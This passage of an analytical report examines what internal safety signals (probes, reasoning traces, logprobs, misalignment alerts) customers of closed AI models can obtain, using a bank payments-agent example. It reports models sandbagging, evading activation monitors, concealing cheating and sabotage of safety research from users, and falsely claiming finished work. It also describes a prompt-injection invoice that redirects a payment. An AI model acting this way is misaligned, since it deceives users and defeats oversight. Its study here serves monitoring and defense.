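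The model's mistakes support the same conclusion. gpt-oss-20b failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures. But it also flagged about three-quarters of all the steps that needed a tool, so it was no more likely to flag a step when the model was about to fail. It seems to have detected what the task required, which is usually in the text. It also raised a false alarm on 23% of the steps that needed no tool.

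The advantage of the probes on SAE features over those on raw activations is that a person can see what triggered them. Gemma's strongest features for tool risk concerned passwords and logins. Searching the conversation for those words would be a natural baseline to compare the probes against.

On a second benchmark that wasn't used to train the probes, their predictions of whether a tool was needed stayed useful, but their risk predictions matched the labels only 44% to 53% of the time. In one trading task, the probe assigned an 84% probability of high risk to a call that only looked up account information.

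### Deception and deliberate underperformance

A model that is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a task, can write the same wrong answer as a model that doesn't know the right one. Its activations might then contain evidence of sandbagging even if its text doesn't.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the two kinds of monitor on this problem. Its probes, trained on examples of deception that the model hadn't written itself, detected underperformance well in the first experiments. A language model that read only the text, with no examples, did worse as the tasks got harder. This makes sense, because an honest model also gets more answers wrong on hard tasks. But the probes also did worse when AISI moved to larger models, harder tasks and models trained specifically to underperform.

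The text reader in that comparison was a modest baseline, and there are other ways to look for sandbagging from outside besides reading single answers. According to OpenAI, the evaluation company Apollo Research gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, and its accuracy didn't fall. That test needs only outputs, but it would miss a model that underperforms for reasons unrelated to the incentive.

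Probes for deception have scored very high on their own test sets. Carmichael cites a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which the probe achieved AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999 but sometimes responded to deception as a topic instead of to an intention to deceive. A bank that discusses fraud with its clients every day would get many false alarms from such a probe.

Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from open-weight models, tests whether lie detectors carry over from one kind of lie to another. The detectors it tested, including ones that use activations, systematically missed some kinds. They did particularly badly when the transcript alone didn't reveal whether the model lied. Internal signals would be most useful for those lies, because a customer can't catch them by reading the transcript.

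A model might also learn to evade a probe. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* found that open-weight models, some with fewer than a billion parameters, can change how strongly their activations represent a concept when told to think about it or not to. In a sandbagging test, however, a model instructed to suppress the signal still couldn't evade a deception probe. Training is a greater danger than instructions, since other researchers have shown that models can learn to evade activation monitors. If a provider trained a model against its own probe, the probe could stop detecting anything.

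### The reasoning trace as a rival signal

Anyone can check a reasoning trace for problems that nobody anticipated, without a probe or labeled examples. Customers are also closer to having the trace than to having any other internal record, since many already receive a summary of it.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, developed a set of tests at OpenAI for how much a monitor can learn from it. They score a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it clears:

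g² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and clears 90% of good ones scores 0.72. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

OpenAI ran these tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. The monitor did substantially better with the trace than with only the model's actions and final answers. It also tended to do better with longer traces.

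AISI found the same pattern in its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI summarizes in the same system card. In one set of tests, the model had a legitimate task and a chance to do something unwanted in secret. Monitors given only the model's actions were much less reliable than monitors given its reasoning, and access to the raw reasoning trace instead of a summary improved reliability further. In another set, AISI asked the model for impossibly good results on machine-learning tasks. The model often downplayed or omitted its cheating when describing its work to the user, but called it cheating in its reasoning.

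A third test placed the model in the middle of work that already contained sabotage of AI safety research. The model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those, it reasoned about the sabotage in its trace but didn't disclose it to the user, so a customer who read only the final message would have missed it.

These results are the clearest sign that customers lose something by not seeing what the provider sees. They don't show how much a customer who gets summaries would lose, because OpenAI's account gives no figures comparing raw and summarized traces. A summary could easily omit the one sentence that mattered without the customer being able to tell.

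Traces also have gaps. When GPT-5.6 Sol's tools failed during a coding task, the model often treated the failure as temporary in its reasoning, and the false claim to have finished appeared only in the answer, so a monitor needs to read both. On moral questions, a user's suggestion sometimes changed the model's conclusion without appearing in the trace. Internal signals might help here, but Bazzani and Mossing couldn't train natural language autoencoders to get better at detecting the influence of misleading hints.

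Models don't always write down that they are cheating. In one analysis of its cybersecurity evaluations, AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models rarely admitted it and didn't flag it in their reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be less open about cheating on other work than it was on the machine-learning tasks.

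Traces could also become less informative as models improve. When OpenAI gave models instructions about how to write their traces, such as avoiding certain words, GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 1.3% of traces about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Both rates are low, but the later GPT-6 Astra does this better than Sol. AISI measured how much mathematics the models could do without writing any reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol could handle problems that take a person about 3.6 minutes, up from 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. A probe might reveal a plan that is missing from the trace because the model never needed to write it down.

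Neither OpenAI's comparison nor AISI's included a monitor that used activations, so neither shows whether a probe would add anything for someone who already has the full trace.

### Which risks justify internal access

For detecting harmful content, the main advantage of internal access is lower cost. A customer can train a text classifier that is about as accurate as a probe, but has to pay to run it on every exchange, while the provider can run a probe on the same exchange for almost nothing. A customer with very serious risks might still want both, since classifiers and probes tend to miss different harmful exchanges.

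For tool use, checks on the request should come first, because they work with any model and the customer can enforce them. To add to these checks, internal signals would have to catch harmful uses of permitted tools, and nobody has yet demonstrated that they do this better than a good text-based monitor.

Detecting factual errors is probably the best near-term use of internal signals for businesses. The relevant information is in the model, mistakes are common, and a score that marked doubtful answers would be easy to act on. Tillman and Mossing's results suggest that a probe trained on the kind of questions a customer asks could be useful. A comparison with logprobs and repeated sampling, which need much less access, is still missing.

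Internal signals could add the most when a model hides its intentions, because a model that deceives successfully leaves little in its answers for a customer to find. For detecting hidden intentions, the evidence is currently stronger for reading the raw reasoning trace than for using probes. Probes would matter most if models stopped writing their intentions down. However, most of the evidence on probes comes from open-weight models that researchers had instructed or trained to deceive, and a probe that detects this staged deception may miss deception that researchers didn't induce.

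## What do customers of closed models get today?

A customer of a closed model gets the model's replies and tool calls, usually a summary of its reasoning, and a short notice when one of the provider's safety systems blocks something. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run probes on their models, but none is known to send customers the scores.

| | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
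|---|---|---|---|
| Text and tool calls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning trace | Summary, plus an encrypted copy | Summary | Summary |
| Logprobs | No | No | For some models |
| Notice of a block | Error code | Stop reason "refusal", with a category | Stop reason, such as "safety" |
| Safety scores | On request, for 13 kinds of content | No known equivalent | Likelihood levels for a few kinds of content |
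| Alerts about the model's own actions | Yes | No known equivalent | No known equivalent |
| Date of information | September to November 2026 | Blocks: 2026; other rows: 2025 | 2025 |

The entries from 2025 may be out of date. That year, Google also let customers choose, for each kind of content, how likely harm had to be before the API blocked a reply.

Anthropic's customers can tell whether a classifier blocked a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and a category that names the policy area. The model's own refusals have the same stop reason, but the category identifies which classifier caused a block, according to Anthropic's billing guide. Customers can have the API automatically retry the request on another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 when a classifier on Claude Fable 5 blocks it. They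 don't learn how close their other requests came to being blocked.

### GPT-6 and the withdrawal of logprobs

OpenAI doesn't show customers the raw reasoning of its hosted models. It offers a summary and, on request, an encrypted copy of the reasoning. Customers can't read the copy, but their software can store it and send it back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

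Customers could once get logprobs from OpenAI's main models. GPT-4o, for example, could return up to 20 alternatives for each token. With GPT-6, OpenAI tells customers to remove logprobs from any request that uses reasoning, along with the settings that control how randomly the model chooses tokens. Users of GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can still get logprobs by turning reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Sol always reasons, as Astra does, so customers who upgraded to it from GPT-6 Sol lost logprobs entirely. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the two Sol models a week apart, to September 22 and September 29, 2026. OpenAI's guide gives no reason for the restriction.

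Logprobs are less useful for a model that reasons before it answers. The probability that the model gives answer a depends on all the traces r it might write first:

p(a) = Σᵣ p(r) · p(a | r)

The answer's logprobs give only p(a | r), the probability of the answer given the one reasoning trace the model wrote. If a model reaches answer A in 60% of its traces and answer B in 40%, and each trace almost determines the answer, the logprobs will show almost complete confidence every time, even though the model is close to evenly split.

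A customer can estimate p(a) without logprobs by asking the question several times. In this example, the customer would see disagreement among five independent attempts 91% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵ − 0.4⁵). However, five attempts cost about five times as much as one, and they don't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

### What a misalignment alert contains

Astra has a text-based monitor, which OpenAI calls "misalignment monitoring", for unrequested actions. It covers consequential steps, such as accessing or transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes.

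The next step depends on how the customer sends its requests. Astra can call tools only through OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API. The monitor can stop a conversation there if the customer uses persisted reasoning, a WebSocket connection (which stays open between messages) or OpenAI's compaction (which shortens a long conversation). Without one of these, it can only send an alert. It doesn't check requests to the older Chat Completions API. However, OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* lists only requests that use one of the three mechanisms as monitored, so a customer can be sure of coverage only by using one of them.

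To get alerts, a customer sets up a webhook, an address on its own server to which OpenAI sends messages. The message contains only an identifier, which the customer's software then uses to fetch the alert. OpenAI's *Safety*, a page of its API reference, lists ten fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| id | The alert's identifier |
| object | The fixed label "safety.alert" |
| created_at | The time of the alert |
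| model | The model that was running |
| request_id | An identifier for finding the request in the customer's records |
| response_id | The same for the response |
| error_type | Potentially unintended data transfer, data access or destructive activity, or "other" |
| reason | A description derived from the error type, or nothing if the request used zero data retention |
| request_paused | Whether the system registered a block on the request |
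| detailed_explanation | A generated explanation, available temporarily for some alerts under zero data retention |

Zero data retention is an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't keep a customer's prompts or responses after processing them.

In the sample alert in OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, the reason, "Potentially unintended data access," only restates the error type, "potentially_unintended_data_access." The alert doesn't include the suspicious action, a quote from the reasoning trace or a score. To find out what happened, the customer has to look up the response in its own logs. Even a value of "true" in the request_paused field doesn't confirm that the agent stopped.

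If the monitor pauses an Astra task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user can usually open the findings, read a full explanation and let the task continue. In the API, the task stops, the customer's software receives HTTP error 403 with the code "misalignment_policy_violation", and nobody can resume the conversation. Because the monitor runs in parallel with the agent, the agent may have sent data or deleted files before the error arrives.

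OpenAI warns that alerts don't form a complete audit history and that a flag doesn't prove the agent did anything wrong. A customer can't check how often either problem occurs, because it doesn't know which requests were nearly flagged.

### Checks on the customer's users

Other checks detect people who misuse the model. These checks can affect a customer whose own staff do nothing wrong, because many businesses send the model text from the public.

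OpenAI applies extra safeguards to API models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI can suspend access to these models after enough suspicious activity, and requests then return the error "cyber_policy". Customers with zero data retention can also get this error on individual requests, sometimes partway through a reply. A customer that needs access back before a seven-day period ends has to contact support.

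A safety identifier is a stable code that the customer sends for each end user, such as a scrambled version of an email address. It lets OpenAI suspend one person, after human review and warnings, when it might otherwise suspend the customer's whole organization. If a bank with a million clients doesn't send identifiers, a few of those clients could cause everyone to lose access to the assistant.

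OpenAI also uses the identifier in its checks for dangerous biology and chemistry. OpenAI says it may delay a suspicious user's replies while it runs further checks, or block the identifier, and that it currently has no way to unblock one. A dashboard shows customers the blocked requests by identifier. The API can also return a warning or deactivation notice for an identifier, which may include a reason.

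### Whose risks these signals cover

For most of these signals, OpenAI chooses the categories, sets the thresholds and reports only the cases that exceed them. Customers can't lower the thresholds, even if they would accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases.

Since June 2026, customers of OpenAI's main APIs have been able to request moderation scores along with a GPT-6 reply. OpenAI scores both the input and the output from 0 to 1 for each of 13 kinds of content, including harassment, self-harm and violence, and customers can set their own threshold for each kind. The scores cover the arguments of a tool call, such as the text of an outgoing email, but not the tool's name or description. They come from a separate classifier of text and images, so they contain no information about GPT-6's activations. They arrive only after the model has finished its reply, and OpenAI warns that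 customers may have to adjust their thresholds when it updates the classifier.

None of the 13 categories covers the mistakes a bank worries about most, such as paying the wrong account, giving unauthorized investment advice or including one client's details in a reply to another. Low scores in all 13 therefore don't show that a payment is correct.

The Decisions API, which became generally available on October 22, 2026, comes closer to a detector for a customer's own risks. It uses GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model, to answer up to 400 questions about a piece of text or an image, each with a fixed type of answer. A bank can ask whether a reply recommends a particular investment, but Luna's answer is based only on the text it is given.

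### A payments agent on a closed model

Suppose the bank builds a second system, an agent that reads suppliers' invoices for business clients and makes the payments. A fraudster sends an invoice and uses hidden text to tell the agent that the supplier has changed banks. The agent treats this as true and calls the payment tool with the fraudster's account number.

If the agent runs on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's signals offer limited protection. The moderation classifier can read the account number but has no category for a wrong one. The misalignment monitor might detect that the agent followed the invoice instead of the client. But a payment isn't a data transfer, a data access or a deletion, so an alert would probably carry the label "other", and it could arrive after the payment had gone out. The reasoning summary may or may not mention the change of account.

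The bank's own software can stop the payment without detecting the deception, by comparing the account number in the tool call with the one on record for that supplier. If the numbers differ, the software holds the payment until an employee has called the supplier on a phone number the bank already had. OpenAI's advice for agents that do sensitive cybersecurity work suits payments equally well. The customer should review each tool call before carrying it out, keep audit logs and refuse the action if the review is unavailable.

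Rules like these work only for mistakes the bank can define in advance. An agent could still pay the right supplier the wrong amount, or pay a genuine invoice twice in slightly different forms. To catch these mistakes, the bank could have another model read the invoice, the client's instructions and the proposed payment. That model could be GPT-6 Luna or one of the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released with open weights so that developers could classify text under their own policies. The new Agents API also offers automatic review, in which a model approves or denies some tool requests. This saves the bank work but leaves OpenAI to judge the risk.

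A text monitor of this kind is cheap. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 invoices a day, each with 20,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, including reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so one invoice costs

20,000 × $10/1,000,000 + 2,000 × $50/1,000,000 = $0.30

or $3,000 a day in total. Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens. If it reads 21,000 tokens per invoice and writes 100, it adds about $22 a day, less than 1%. With this setup, the bank keeps all of Astra's ability and gives up the full reasoning trace and every internal signal. It also depends on OpenAI not suspending its access or stopping a task by mistake.

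### Why a second model's activations are not a substitute

The bank could also run an open-weight model on its own server, feed it each transcript from Astra and train probes on the open-weight model's activations. But the probes would measure how that model processes the text, not anything inside Astra.

Two models that behave identically can have different activations. If a model's residual stream has the value h at some layer, and R is a rotation, a developer can multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R and adjust every matrix that reads from it by the inverse rotation. The two changes cancel, and a rotation doesn't affect the length of h, so the rescaling steps can work as before. The new model gives exactly the same replies, but its stream holds Rh at that layer.

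A probe trained on the original model fails on the new one. With h = (3, 1) and probe weights w = (1, −1), the probe's score is 3 − 1 = 2. A quarter turn leaves the model's behavior unchanged but changes h to (−1, 3), so the score becomes −1 − 3 = −4.

If someone has activations from both models for the same texts, they can try to fit a matrix M that translates between them:

minimize Σ ‖h_A − M h_B‖²

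Here h_A comes from the closed model and h_B from the open one. The bank has no values of h_A, so it can't fit a rotation between the two. Real models also differ by more than a rotation. They have different training data, sizes and abilities, and one may encode information that the other lacks.

Astra's hidden reasoning makes the difference larger. Astra wrote perhaps a thousand tokens of reasoning before choosing the account number, and its later activations depend on those tokens. The open-weight model has only the invoice, the summary and the tool call.

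A probe on a second model can still be useful as a text classifier. It might detect that an invoice contains instructions addressed to an AI system, because that is a property of the invoice. The second model might also work out the correct amount, and if its answer differs from Astra's, the bank has good reason to hold the payment. But the second model can't show that Astra detected the discrepancy and paid anyway. The bank needs Astra's own activations for that.

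### Running the payments agent on an open-weight model

If the bank runs the agent itself on gpt-oss-120b, the agent's activations are on the bank's hardware. The bank can also read the whole reasoning trace and rerun old transcripts through the same weights, which reproduces the activations apart from small rounding differences.

The bank would probably start with NNsight, the research tool that lets users write experiments with getters and setters. Its engineers could run a few thousand past invoices through the model, save activations from several layers and find which layer best separates correct payments from mistakes. For live traffic, they could serve the model with vLLM and add the vLLM Hook plug-in, which records chosen internal states during ordinary requests. The payment software would wait for the probe's score before carrying out a tool call. The plug-in's prompt-injection detector,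 which measures attention to the original instructions, would also suit this agent.

The bank would have to decide what to store. One layer's activations for a 22,000-token task take 127 megabytes at two bytes a number, or about 1.3 terabytes a day for 10,000 invoices. Keeping only the last 32 tokens before each payment would take less than 2 gigabytes a day. If the bank keeps only the score, it needs almost no storage, but it can't train a better probe later without rerunning the transcripts.

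For hijacked payments, a probe would add little to the account check. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 invoices a day, and on average one of them hijacks it. A probe that catches 90% of hijacked payments and flags 1% of honest ones would catch about one fraud a day and raise 100 false alarms. If 200 payments a day go to new or changed accounts and the bank uses the probe only on those, the false alarms fall to two a day. But if employees call the supplier in all 200 cases anyway, the probe only helps them decide whom to call first.

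Misread invoices are a better target for the probe. The bank has labeled examples from payments its staff corrected, and the account check doesn't catch wrong amounts. The model's activations may also show uncertainty about a figure that looks ordinary in the tool call. The bank would still have to compare the probe with logprobs, which it can also get from its own server, and with having another model read the invoice.

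OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, 13 months before Astra, so the bank would give up the improvements in closed models since then. Newer open-weight models narrow the gap. The bank would also lose OpenAI's misalignment monitor and take on the work of securing, updating and testing the system. A weaker agent may make more mistakes, including some that a probe can't detect.

The table gives rough daily costs for the 10,000 invoices. The self-hosted cost is for two graphics processors rented at $3 an hour each, assuming that two are enough to run the agent. They would have to process an average of about 2,300 input tokens and 230 output tokens a second, and busy hours could require more. The closed models' costs are based on list prices, without discounts for repeated text.

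| Option | Daily model cost | Capability given up | Internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with the bank's own rules | $3,000 | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra with rules and a Luna monitor | $3,022 | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra with an open-weight monitor on two processors | $3,144 | None | Only the monitor's own |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with the bank's own rules | $600 | Some | None |
| gpt-oss-120b with probes | $144 | Probably the most | All |

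The table leaves out wages and the cost of mistakes, which could cancel the savings from self-hosting. The self-hosted agent saves $2,856 a day compared with Astra, or 29 cents per invoice. If correcting a wrong payment takes $10 of an employee's time, that saving disappears once the weaker self-hosted agent's error rate is about 2.9 percentage points higher than Astra's. Compared with GPT-6.1 Sol, the saving is under 5 cents per invoice, and an extra 0.5 percentage points of errors would cancel it. Paying even one engineer to maintain the system would use up much of that smaller saving.

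A strict data policy could still determine whether a customer can use a closed model. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days if they use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible customers, and its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system meant to detect misuse across several interactions while keeping that protection. A bank that can't let invoices leave its own servers can use neither company's hosted API. It would have to run an open-weight model anyway, and adding a probe would then take few extra resources.

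## What do structured-access proposals and current rules offer, and to whom?

Almost every proposal for deeper access to closed models would give it to researchers, auditors or other outside evaluators. Customers appear in these proposals mainly as users of the ordinary API or readers of audit reports. EU law similarly gives a business that builds on another company's model a right to documentation about the model, while evaluators and the European Commission can get access to the model itself.

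### From structured access to a research API

Structured access was first proposed for all users of a model. Shevlane's post *Sharing Powerful AI Models* describes it as a middle option between publishing a model and keeping it private. The developer keeps the weights, and other people use or study the model through an interface with rules. The original 2022 paper, which the post summarizes, defines it as constructing "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The controls are meant to stop the user from doing harm with the model and from copying it.

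Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3. Researchers could query it, and companies could build products on it if OpenAI approved the use. OpenAI banned some uses, such as targeted political advertising, and could cut off anyone who broke the rules. Shevlane valued this control because the harm from a new technology often becomes clear only when it is too late to undo. A developer who offers a model through an API can shut off access later, which isn't possible once people have downloaded the weights.

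Over time, OpenAI gave GPT-3's ordinary users deeper access, letting them fetch embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) and fine-tune the model on their own data. Shevlane wanted researchers to also get copies of the model from earlier stages of training, and to be able to send in code that analyzed the model remotely and returned only the results. Developers could give researchers special logins with deeper access than commercial users had. Shevlane gives no reason in the post for offering commercial users less.

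*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines which kinds of access researchers need. Bucknall and Trager surveyed published safety research, interviewed AI researchers and sorted access into five groups: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and having background information such as the training data. Limited access had led some researchers to drop projects, including ones about behavior that appears only in the most capable models. Most evaluations needed only sampling. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its behavior, needed much more access and often involved both inspecting and modifying internals.

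Bucknall and Trager recommended that providers build a "research API" for trusted researchers working on relevant projects. Its core features would be logits, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, continued access to old versions, sets of related models, and more information about each model. The list doesn't include activations, even though the proposal was meant for researchers. The people they interviewed agreed that mature interpretability methods would be valuable for safety evaluations but disagreed about how attainable those methods were. Three large providers now run probes in production, so the case for including activations is stronger than it was in 2023.

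The research API's guiding principle was "minimally sufficient access", meaning that each researcher gets the least access the work requires. Under the same principle, a customer would need very little. The bank with the payments agent, for example, would need only one score per payment from a probe that the provider runs. That score would reveal less about the model than logits do.

### The argument for deeper audits

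In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need white-box access as well as black-box access, because black-box tests can find failures but can't rule them out. White-box access makes a clean result better evidence of safety, and information about how the developer built the model helps the auditor decide where to look. A business that tests its assistant before launch has the same difficulty interpreting a clean result, but Casper and colleagues wrote about audits and proposed nothing for customers.

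The position paper by Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, from the same year, offers a framework that can more easily include customers. It treats an access decision as a choice of model aspect, access style and access group. A provider could give auditors full access to a model's activations, for example, or give paying customers the score from a single probe. The paper doesn't propose either policy. Its recommendations are for evaluation organizations, AI companies, governments and international bodies, which it urges to base access decisions on evidence.

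### Three access levels for outside evaluators

Charnock and colleagues made the general demand for deeper access more specific by proposing three levels for outside evaluators, who test a model for dangerous capabilities, usually before its release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give such evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

- Access Level 1 (AL1) consists of black-box access and basic information. The evaluator can also read raw reasoning traces, try helpful-only versions and versions from different points in training, and switch off the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. This level might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
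- Access Level 2 (AL2) adds logprobs, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and the responses of the safety classifiers. It might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last one.
- Access Level 3 (AL3) adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a loss function of the evaluator's choice, and direct access to the classifiers. It might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

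Evaluators would get at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at AL3.

Even AL1 gives an evaluator more than a customer of GPT-6 Astra gets, because it includes the raw reasoning trace. The basic information at this level also includes figures on how well the provider's safety filters perform. Customers would find those figures useful too, and a provider could share them without giving access to the model's internals. Some of the other information is even slighter, such as a statement OpenAI once gave METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results.

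The logprobs in AL2 save evaluators time. Suppose a model gives a forbidden one-word answer with probability p = 0.01. An evaluator who samples n answers and counts the forbidden ones gets an estimate of p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 samples, the standard error is about 0.01, as large as p. Reducing it to 0.001 would take 9,900 samples. With logprobs, a single run gives p exactly, as long as the model answers without reasoning first. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that a company that can't give evaluators more time could partly compensate by giving them deeper access. They don't think access can fully substitute for time, or time for access, because some flaws, such as hidden backdoors, are very hard to find from outside however long the evaluator has.

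Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach, because they expect it to add little security risk and think existing technical and legal safeguards could address most of that risk. AL3 is more experimental. They report that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had tried white-box methods only on open models. They based the levels on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further.

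The levels work as a common scale only if people assign the same access to the same level. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopted AL1 to AL3 four months later but moved several items between levels.

| Access | Level in Charnock and colleagues | Level in Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | AL1 | AL2 |
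| System prompt | AL1 | AL2 |
| Logprobs | AL2 | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | AL2 | AL2 |
| Selected activations | Not listed | AL2 |
| All activations | AL3 | AL3 |

The row for selected activations matters most for probes. Charnock and colleagues classify some activations as grey-box information but leave them out of AL2, so an evaluator at that level couldn't run a probe. Hurel and colleagues include selected activations in AL2, so an evaluator might be able to run one if the activations came from a suitable layer.

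### Keeping evaluators' access secure

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank on defense and security. It came out of three workshops in late 2025, with contributions from 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluation organizations and cybersecurity. Google supported the project. The framework covers access to closed models by evaluation companies and independent researchers. It leaves out open models and government regulators, and doesn't deal with customers.

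Hurel and colleagues match types of access to seven categories of security risk, from model theft to logins that stay active after an evaluation ends. They treat reading a model's internals and changing them as separate types of access. They assign each mitigation task to the developer, the evaluator or both. They conclude that risk rises gradually with access, and that access that looks harmless can help an attacker take a further step.

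The security principles they recommend would not all suit customers equally well. Access that ends on a fixed date works for a four-week evaluation, but the bank needs its monitor for as long as the payments agent runs. The principle of least privilege, which limits each party to what its task requires, would be easier to apply to the bank than to an evaluator, because the bank knows in advance that it wants a score for each payment. An evaluator often can't tell what it will need until it finds something odd.

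### Audits that customers could read

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far other people can rely on an auditor's conclusion. They differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator can do with a model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to current best practice, as a baseline for all developers of frontier models, and they want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organizationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

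The access auditors would need depends on the audit's level and scope. It could include model internals, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance documents and interviews with staff. Customers would get none of this access, but they are part of the intended audience. Brundage and colleagues list users first among those who need a reliable way to check that promised safeguards exist. One of their four categories of risk is unintended behavior by the model, including errors that harm users or their property, which would cover a mistaken payment. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would read the full report, while everyone else would get a summarized or redacted version.

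The bank could learn from an audit of this kind that OpenAI's misalignment monitor exists, that it works roughly as described and how often it misses things, but not whether anything looked wrong inside the model during a particular payment. Audits also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when they stop being true. They also want automated checks for changes in an API's behavior between audits. They suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems for sensitive uses. A large private customer could ask for audits in its contract.

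### Access to use a model and access to study it

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from July 2026, responds to the concern that AI companies' own staff will soon have far better models than anyone else. It argues for "model access parity", meaning a small gap between insiders' and outsiders' access. A fixed delay in outsiders' access does more damage as progress speeds up. In the post's illustration for February 2029, the best internal model makes software research 84 times as fast, while a model three months older makes it 9 times as fast. The post cautions that these figures probably overstate the gap for outsiders, who do other kinds of work.

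The outsiders it covers are safety researchers, evaluators, academics, grantmakers and others "trying to make the future go well". It explicitly excludes the public, competing AI companies and, for the most part, governments. It doesn't list ordinary business customers.

Parity in this sense mostly means being able to use the best models. A reply to the post describes studying the models as a separate and about equally important need. To study a model, outsiders need interfaces for fine-tuning, accessing internals and prefilling replies. Deployers share needs with both users and researchers. The bank bought the payments agent to do a job, but supervising the agent requires some of the same access as studying it.

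The reply makes a fairly optimistic case for getting these interfaces built. As AI companies grow, they will want to depend less on trusting every employee, which gives them a reason to build internal interfaces that stay safe even if an adversary gets a login. Opening those interfaces to a few outsiders would then take little extra effort. If there were one outsider for every five employees with access, the reply suggests, the added risk could be small. That argument doesn't cover customers, who far outnumber employees, although the same secure interfaces might make it easier to offer them narrower access.

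Access is uneven even among established evaluators. In the same discussion, one commenter said that OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards to test before release. Another reported that the evaluator Apollo Research had no access to a version of Claude Fable 5 without its strict classifiers for AI research.

### What outside testers of GPT-5.6 could see

Some outsiders have already received a provider's internal safety signals. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organizations an API endpoint that behaved like the product. While attacking the model, they could see its safety classifiers' labels in real time and read the reasoning of the safety reasoner, the language model that decides whether to block a reply. Their access began on June 3 and lasted more than a month. OpenAI called this access unprecedented and contrasted it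 with "ordinary product access", which would have made it much harder to probe the safeguards systematically.

AISI had the same signals, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and the model's full reasoning traces. It did not have the traces of the earlier models it used for comparison, so OpenAI advises caution about comparisons that depend on traces. When an evaluator's access changes from one model to the next, it is hard to tell whether the models themselves have changed.

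OpenAI doesn't say whether the labels came from its activation classifiers or from the older kind. GPT-5.6 Sol uses both, so some of the labels probably depended on activations. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic had already given AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, information about their safeguards by 2025, including classifier scores, known weaknesses and design details.

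These cases show that a provider can share its safety system's verdicts with outsiders during a conversation. But the recipients were a handful of organizations that providers chose and trusted, so the cases are weak evidence about what would happen with thousands of customers. The testers' purpose also differed from a deployer's. They used the verdicts to find weaknesses in the safeguards for OpenAI to fix, while a deployer would use them to decide whether to trust the current reply.

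Security teams can apply for OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, and life-science organizations for its Trusted Access for Biology Research. OpenAI checks who applicants are and what they plan to do, then lets those it approves use its models for work that the standard safeguards would block. As OpenAI describes them, the programs don't let members see any more of what happens inside the models. They do show that a provider can vet business customers and give them different terms, which a provider would probably want to do before sharing anything sensitive.

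### Where customers appear in the proposals

The table lists who would get deeper access under each proposal or arrangement, and what customers would get.

| Proposal or arrangement | Who gets deeper access | What customers get |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane | Researchers | The ordinary API |
| Bucknall and Trager | Trusted researchers | Nothing specified |
| Casper and colleagues | Auditors | Nothing specified |
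| Kembery and colleagues | Left open, by group | Nothing specified |
| Charnock and colleagues | Outside evaluators | More reason to trust safety claims |
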